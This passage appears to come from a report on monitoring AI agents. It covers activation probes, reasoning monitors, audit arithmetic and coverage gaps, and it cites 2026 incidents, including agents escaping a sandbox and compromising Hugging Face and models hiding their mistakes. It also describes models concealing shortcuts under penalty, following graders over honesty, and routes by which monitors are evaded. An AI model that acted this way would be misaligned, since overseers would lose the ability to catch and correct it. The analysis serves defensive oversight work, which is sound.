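Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a related problem in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

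A monitor that depended on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start of the run and more than one in three by the end. The penalty probably caused this change, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. Since this result concerns written reasoning, not activations, it doesn't show whether a probe would also have missed the shortcuts the model didn't mention.

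### Choosing data and model versions by their scores

Developers can create pressure toward low monitor scores without making the score part of the reward. They might delete flagged attempts from the training data, or train several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags. This pressure exists whenever the scores affect which data or version they keep.

Wong and colleagues tested dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them. The probe kept its signal, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a language model, dropping attempts was no better than penalising them. Dropping flagged attempts may therefore preserve a probe's signal without preventing the model from cheating.

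Choosing the version with the fewest flagged outputs risks favoring one on which the monitor works less well. Suppose a developer trains 10 versions, and the number of harmful outputs the monitor flags has a standard deviation of 10 across them. Half of that variance comes from real differences in harm and half from differences in how well the monitor works on each version. The version with the fewest flags would have about 15 fewer than average, but only about half of that improvement would be real.

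Choosing one of 10 versions puts much weaker pressure on the model than reinforcement learning does, since each coding run in the experiment scored about 100,000 attempts. But the pressure will keep building if a developer uses the same monitor to choose every new release. The developer should measure recall again on each version it selects, with harmful examples that weren't used in the selection.

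### A model that expects someone to check

To evade a monitor deliberately, a model needs some indication that the monitor is present, some information about what it responds to, and a goal strong enough to make the model act on that information. It must also be able to control what the monitor measures. A model can change the words that a text classifier reads, but it doesn't normally have access to a probe's weights or its own risk score.

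There is good evidence that training can make models pay attention to whoever judges them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, one on a set in which the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other on a set in which these preferences were reversed. They used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because a model might disbelieve such instructions or recognise them as a test.

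They then gave the models coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with 78 for the late version.

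In similar tests of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers more often. The models' preferences changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. Training on cheating also had a strong effect, as the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points before such training and by 86 afterwards.

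Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make traits like this more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as trying to please the grader.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader, so their result is relevant to the provider's problem. A model that follows its grader may behave well where it expects a good monitor and badly where it expects none. But the experiment tested whose wishes the models followed, not whether they could lower a monitor's score. The versions tested also lacked the safety training developers normally add before release.

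A real incident comes closer to deliberate evasion. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden (2026) explain in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many of the agents already had the answers they needed. OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained those answers, but these agents expected such a check, so they kept going and looked for ways to defeat it.

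This shows that current agents can plan around oversight, but it doesn't show an agent controlling a probe's output. That would be much stronger evidence that models can deliberately keep their scores below the provider's threshold.

### Should developers train on what monitors find?

OpenAI keeps its monitors' results out of the rewards for individual outputs to avoid giving agents an incentive to obfuscate or evade. The worry goes back to its research on written reasoning, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*) found that a monitor could be far more effective if it read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI warned that training the reasoning to meet specific criteria might improve performance for a while but would not remove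 all misbehaviour, and could teach a model to hide its intent. It recommended against strong pressure of this kind. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite Google's accident as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Many safety researchers would apply the same rule to activations, because they think internal signals are most valuable as a test that plays no part in training. A developer that trains a model to behave better can still read the model's reasoning to check whether the change is real. If the developer also trains on the reasoning, it can still check the activations. But if it trains on the activations too and the probe stops flagging outputs, it has no deeper signal left to check.

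Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that this research shouldn't be off limits. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and experiments can settle whether activations are a more fragile measure than behaviour. Internal signals might also help with questions that developers can't answer by observing behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) has many tools, so a change that breaks one kind of probe may leave others working.

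Nanda also argues that a monitor faces less pressure if the model has an easy way to succeed honestly. The experiment with Wong and Engels offers some support, since 60% of the runs without a monitor ended in cheating on easier coding problems, compared with 100% on the hard ones. But Nanda doesn't know whether using internal signals to train frontier models would do more good than harm. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, because these might eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

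One reader answered that developers tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise, so research showing that internal signals improve training could lead companies to use them before anyone checks what damage this does. Another pointed out that many reward models, which score outputs during training, already work much like a probe on a model's last layer, and this doesn't seem to have seriously harmed interpretability.

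*Features as Rewards* (2026) already uses a probe as the reward for training a model to make factually correct claims, because no automatic check for correctness is both reliable and inexpensive. Goodfire goes further with *intentional design*, a proposal to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

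Using monitors in training can improve a model's behaviour. In a second experiment by Wong and colleagues, a flawed reward encouraged a model to agree with patients' mistaken guesses about their illnesses. With a more capable monitor, a lower threshold and easier training questions, the model agreed with these guesses only as often as a model trained without the flaw. A probe did nearly as well when the researchers dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. No method in the study removed bad behaviour completely without reducing performance.

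Besides better behaviour, the provider needs scores it can trust when it chooses the day's 500 reviews, and those scores are harder to trust if the monitor has shaped the model's training. Keeping the review monitor out of individual rewards seems the better default until there is evidence from larger models.

The findings can still be useful in training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports cheating in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks. It suggests using probes to pause runs in which a model is cheating, and to find broken or impossible tasks so developers can fix them before training continues. Fixing a task removes the reason to cheat without rewarding the model for a low probe score. Developers may still stop fixing tasks once the probes stop flagging runs, so some pressure toward low scores remains, but much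 less.

### Separate monitors and different kinds of evidence

The provider could keep one monitor entirely out of training and compare its flags with those from the monitors used to improve the model. If a training monitor's flags fall by 80% but the separate monitor's fall by only 20%, the model has probably improved less than the 80% drop suggests.

Agreement between a monitor used in training and a separate monitor would be less reassuring. When Wong and colleagues trained models against the verdicts of one language model acting as a monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined. The accuracy of three other language models not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Most of the loss carried over, perhaps because the monitors shared weaknesses. A separate monitor also gradually becomes less useful as a check if the provider rejects every model version that it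 flags.

Monitors that use different evidence should help more. Goodfire found that its probes caught cheating that monitors of written reasoning missed. In Google's accident, shortcuts became more common in the finished solutions but were mentioned less in the reasoning. A provider that tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. Providers should therefore investigate when two kinds of evidence that used to agree begin to diverge, even if total flags are falling.

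But a model could change in a way that affects all of the provider's monitors. Of these defences, only random audits give an output a chance of review however low its scores are.

### How long could a repeated act go unnoticed?

Suppose a model does the same harmful thing again and again, and its scores always stay below the threshold. The provider sends a random 5% of unflagged outputs to a second monitor, as in the two-stage audit described earlier. If the second monitor recognises 80% of these acts and people confirm 90% of the ones it flags, the chance of catching any one act is

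$$q = 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.036$$

If the draws are independent, the chance that n acts all escape is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the first catch comes after 1/q acts on average. For the two-stage audit, that is about 28. The table compares it with 100 random reviews a day by people alone, out of 10 million outputs:

| Audit | Chance of catching one act | Average number of acts up to the first catch | Acts needed for a 95% chance of a catch |
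|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sample, second monitor, then people | 3.6% | 28 | 82 |
| 100 random human reviews a day | 0.0009% | 111,000 | 333,000 |

If the model acts 50 times a day, the two-stage audit will catch it in a little over half a day on average, and people alone will take about six years. If it acts once a week, even the two-stage audit will need about half a year. The model may act a few more times after it is caught, before the provider responds.

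These figures assume that the model can't predict which outputs the provider will draw. Similarly, in Gans and Holden's model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if agents can't learn the draws in advance and the evidence survives attempts to conceal it. The provider should therefore make the draw after an agent has finished and keep records where the agent can't change them. Since the provider writes the training objective, it can also make the penalty larger than the gain.

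They also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. The second monitor might then recognise far fewer than 80% of them. If it recognises only 10%, the average rises from 28 acts to 222.

A complete blind spot in the second monitor is worse. Suppose its 80% recall means that it detects every case of four kinds of harm and no cases of a fifth, equally common kind. The two-stage audit would never catch the fifth kind, however often it occurs. The purely human audit would catch it after about 111,000 acts on average, if reviewers recognise it 90% of the time. Although this is slow, the chance of catching such harm is a reason to keep at least a few random reviews that no monitor has filtered.

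### One act that does all the damage

The bound limits how often a model can repeat an act, so it offers little protection against one that needs to happen only once. If a model makes a single attempt to disable a hospital's computers, the two-stage audit has a 96.4% chance of missing it. In the other 3.6% of cases, people will probably confirm the attack after the damage is done.

Sending every unflagged output to the second monitor would raise the chance of recognising the attack to 72%, but reviewing it afterwards wouldn't prevent it. Earlier audits may find nothing, because a model that behaves well until it gets one valuable opportunity has no earlier violations.

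Acts like this have to be reviewed before they happen. Suppose 200 agent runs a day reach a point where the next action could do severe and irreversible harm. Software could pause all of them, whatever their scores, until a person had reviewed the action. That would use 200 of the provider's 500 daily reviews, and reviewers who recognise 90% of attacks would stop those attacks before they happened. The provider can reduce the number of reviews by giving fewer agents the access needed for such actions. Where agents could erase the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend reducing what the agents gain from a violation, for example by giving them credit for stopping, or leaving them fewer ways to conceal it.

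## How do the systems now in use work, and how well?

OpenAI combines many of these methods to watch the AI agents it runs internally. The system it described in October 2026 has four automatic layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a team of people who act on the results.

In Layer 0, activation probes pass on all activity that looks suspicious and a random 5% of the rest. In Layer 1, a language model reviews the record of what the agent did. In Layer 2, an agent investigates the cases that model escalates, and Layer 3 is a wider automated investigation. Human responders then decide whether to step in.

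Suppose the provider builds something similar around its own probe, which flags 90 of the day's 100 harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the reviewer model flags 80% of the harmful outputs it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, and that the investigating agent keeps 95% of the harmful cases it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. This is roughly what each stage would receive in a day, leaving out Layer 3:

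| Stage | Outputs received | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Reviewer model | 595,000 | 90.5 |
| Investigating agent | 6,000 | 72 |
| People | 370 | 69 |

If the reviewer model's flagged outputs went straight to people, people would receive 6,000 and have time to read 500. A random 500 would contain about 6 harmful outputs. When the investigating agent screens the flagged outputs first, people can read everything that reaches them, including 69 harmful outputs.

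The later layers receive few cases, so they can put far more effort into each one. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) illustrates how much work a thorough investigation takes. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It had to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had improvised. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript of a million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of that length.

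METR used AI models instead and spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, the provider would pay $1.8 million a day to investigate all 6,000 cases, though most would be much shorter than METR's transcripts. METR also said the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable. An automated investigation can clear a harmful case by mistake, so the provider should have people read a few of the cases that the later layers clear.

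### How many recorded incidents does it flag?

OpenAI tested its system on incidents it had already recorded. The system flagged 79.6% of them as urgent, 90.3% for at least a security review, and 91.4% for at least a misalignment review, which looks for models acting against their developers' intentions. These percentages fit a set of 93 incidents, of which the system would have marked 74 as urgent, sent 10 more to a security review and one more to a misalignment review, and missed 8. With so few incidents, the 79.6% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points from chance alone.

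The result depended heavily on the reviewer model. The three that OpenAI tried flagged 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of the incidents as urgent. OpenAI cautions that it tuned the prompt for the best of the three, so the other two might do better with their own prompts. The difference could be large, because Pramod and colleagues found that changing the question in the prompt could move a monitor's performance from near chance to near perfect. If OpenAI tuned the prompt on the same incidents, the 79.6% also overstates how well the best model would do on new ones.

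The percentages don't measure how many harmless runs the system would also mark as urgent, so we can't tell from them whether a team could keep up with the alerts.

A more capable reviewer may also be closely related to the model it monitors. If the two colluded to hide some kind of misbehaviour, a test on incidents without collusion wouldn't reveal that. A less capable model might be less likely to collude, but OpenAI's comparison suggests that it could miss far more.

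### A replay of the July intrusion

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face intrusion through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. An alert that late can't prevent an escape, but it could limit what the agents do next. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

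A replay can't show whether people would have acted on the alert, and OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings gives reason to doubt it. On June 27, weeks before the intrusion, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff let the test continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. Sabin reports that OpenAI now acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

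If staff act on only half of the correct alerts, the system stops no more harm than one with half the recall whose staff act on every correct alert. The provider should therefore test the staff's response as well as the monitors, for example by replaying an old incident without warning the people on call.

OpenAI has since changed how it handles problems after they are found. Any employee can report a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, such as those involving other companies, can take longer. The first six cases included models that hid their mistakes and models that uploaded files to public websites. The earliest dated from the previous October, about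 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch these incidents and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Many security experts think basic security measures could have prevented many of the incidents. Better monitoring is a poor substitute for properly blocking an agent's access to the internet.

### What the probe layer changes

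OpenAI's earlier system, described in March 2026, used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read nearly all of the company's internal coding traffic, including the agents' written reasoning and the commands they ran. It had no probe layer. More serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. Over five months, about 1,000 runs out of tens of millions reached people, or about seven a day. If there were 20 million runs, that was 1 in 20,000, the same share as the provider can review.

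With probes in front, the reviewer model has much less to read. If the probes flag a share q of the traffic, the reviewer model reads

$$q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

For q = 1%, this is just under 6% of the traffic, about a seventeenth of what the reviewer would read without probes. The random sample makes up most of that 6%. Doubling q to 2% would raise the total only to 6.9%, so a developer that already reviews the random sample can set the probes' threshold quite low without adding much reading.

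The disadvantage is that the reviewer model never receives most of the harmful runs the probes miss. If the probes flag a share r of all harmful runs, the share that reaches the reviewer is

$$r + 0.05\,(1-r)$$

With r = 90%, 90.5% of harmful runs reach the reviewer. If the reviewer flags 79.6% of the harmful runs it reads, the probes and reviewer together flag about 72% of all harmful runs. The reviewer would flag 79.6% if it read every run, so adding probes lowers recall unless the developer uses the savings from reading fewer runs to make up the difference.

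A developer could use the savings from probes to pay for a better reviewer. If it can afford to have OpenAI's middle reviewer model read all of its traffic, or the best one read about 6% selected by probes, the middle one would flag 63.4% of harmful runs. The best one would flag more than that as long as the probes catch at least 79% of harmful runs. This estimate takes the results on recorded incidents at face value and assumes that the best model does equally well on the runs the probes select. The developer could also spend the savings on monitoring traffic it didn't monitor before.

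Probes may also make review more timely, because a probe can trigger the reviewer model while the agent is still working, without the compute needed for a language model to reread the run after every message.

OpenAI can use the random 5% to check the probes. Suppose that in one month, people confirm 30 harmful runs flagged by the probes and 3 from the random sample. Since the sample includes one run in 20, the probes missed an estimated 60 harmful runs and caught only a third of the total, leaving aside those the later layers failed to recognise. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The number missed could plausibly be from 12 to 175, so the probes' recall could be between about 15% and 70%. After a year at the same rate, the range for recall would narrow to roughly 26% to 42%.

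### Incidents nobody has recorded

An incident gets onto OpenAI's record because an employee, a security tool or an earlier monitor noticed it. Such incidents are probably easier to detect than the rest. If a share k of all incidents is on record, the system's overall recall is

$$k\,r_{\text{recorded}} + (1-k)\,r_{\text{unrecorded}}$$

Suppose the system flags 79.6% of recorded incidents as urgent and would flag 30% of unrecorded ones. Its overall recall would be 55% if half of all incidents are on record, but 35% if only a tenth are. OpenAI's test measures recall on recorded incidents. Nobody knows the recall on unrecorded incidents or what share of all incidents is recorded.

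Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many animals live in an area when they can catch only some of them. The method, called capture–recapture, compares two independent searches. If one search finds n₁ cases, the other finds n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose employees report 20 incidents and a monitor finds 60, including 15 of those 20. The monitor found 75% of the reported incidents. If it also found 75% of the unreported ones, there were 80 incidents in total.

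OpenAI made a similar comparison in March, and its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. By the same arithmetic, the monitor would have found every incident, which is hard to believe. Employees and monitors both mostly notice blatant misbehaviour, so the two searches aren't statistically independent. In the example with 80 incidents, another 100 subtle ones could have escaped both the employees and the monitor. The estimate would still be 80, but the monitor's true recall would be 33%.

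Simulated attacks can cover harms that nobody has recorded yet, but only those the testers think of. OpenAI uses them along with audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system. If the reviewer model flags 95% of simulated attacks, the investigating agent keeps 80% of those, and people recognise 80% of what they read, the whole system catches only 61%. Publishing the 95% figure would make the system look much more effective than it is, so a developer should report the overall rate, along with how long each attack took to reach a person.

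OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial auditing as three ways to find out how its models behave, and explains where each falls short. Incidents found through fixed tests or auditing are useful for testing the monitors, because the monitors weren't used to find them.

### Traffic that no monitor scores

Monitors can flag only the outputs they receive, so the share of all harmful outputs they catch is c × r, where c is the share of harmful outputs that are in monitored traffic and r is the monitors' recall on that traffic. A provider can easily mistake c for the share of all traffic that it monitors. If it monitors 99% of its outputs but half of the harmful ones are in the other 1%, its monitors can catch at most half of the harmful outputs.

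OpenAI's March system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but at the time of the July intrusion, no such monitor was running on the cybersecurity tests in which the agents escaped. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. It also concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

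A monitor that only alerted people would not have spoiled a test of how well an agent could hack, whereas blocking the agent's actions would have. Tests that ask a capable model to hack are also among the riskiest traffic a developer has, so they should be the last traffic a developer leaves unmonitored. Monitoring coverage can also shrink during an incident. Sabin reports that the agents read hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

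The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models could use them without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers might have caught reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and had vetted many of them poorly.

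Anthropic could still investigate because it had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

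This is fairly reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts. Although none of the 30 sampled red-teaming transcripts were concerning, about 34 of the full 378 could still have been. The more serious uncertainty is how much Sonnet 5 missed, since people read only what it had flagged.

Anthropic concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. It learned of a related problem only from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an API key that gave them direct access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web, Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks without the biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

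A provider can find such gaps by comparing the number of outputs its servers produce with the number of scores its monitor stores. The monitor's alerts are little help, because traffic that bypasses the monitor produces none. If the servers produce 10 million outputs in a day and the monitor stores 9.6 million scores, 400,000 outputs have gone unscored, and someone should find out where they came from. The provider can also check every route into its models, including contractors' tools and internal tests, by sending a message designed to set off the monitor and confirming that it arrives in the review queue.

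monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test the companies' claims about monitoring one at a time. These include the claims that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a model operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Separate tests are sensible because a high score on one claim can hide a failure on another. For example, even a perfect detector would have caught nothing in July if it wasn't running.

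### When the provider keeps no text

Some business customers have privacy agreements under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's replies soon after answering. Monitors can still score this traffic, because the text and activations exist while the model is working, and software can still block a reply. But people can't review the conversations once they're deleted. If the provider later discovers a new kind of misuse, it also can't search them for earlier cases, as Anthropic was able to do with its contractors' transcripts.

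Suppose 2 million of the provider's daily outputs come from such customers, including 20 of the 100 harmful ones. Human review can then find at most 80. Random audits can't measure harm in the deleted traffic, because reviewers can't read those outputs. Applying the rate of harm found in the other 8 million outputs could give too low an estimate, because people with something to hide have good reason to prefer an account that keeps no records.

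The provider could keep a monitor's findings without keeping the conversation, if its contracts allow this. For example, the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. A reviewer could see from these that one customer had received 50 high scores in a week and ask that customer to investigate. The scores and explanations would rarely be enough to prove misuse or correct a false alarm.

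Alternatively, an agreement could let the provider keep only the text its monitors flag. How much privacy customers would give up depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the provider would keep about 20,000 harmless outputs a day from these customers, far more than anyone could review. At 0.005%, it would keep about 100.
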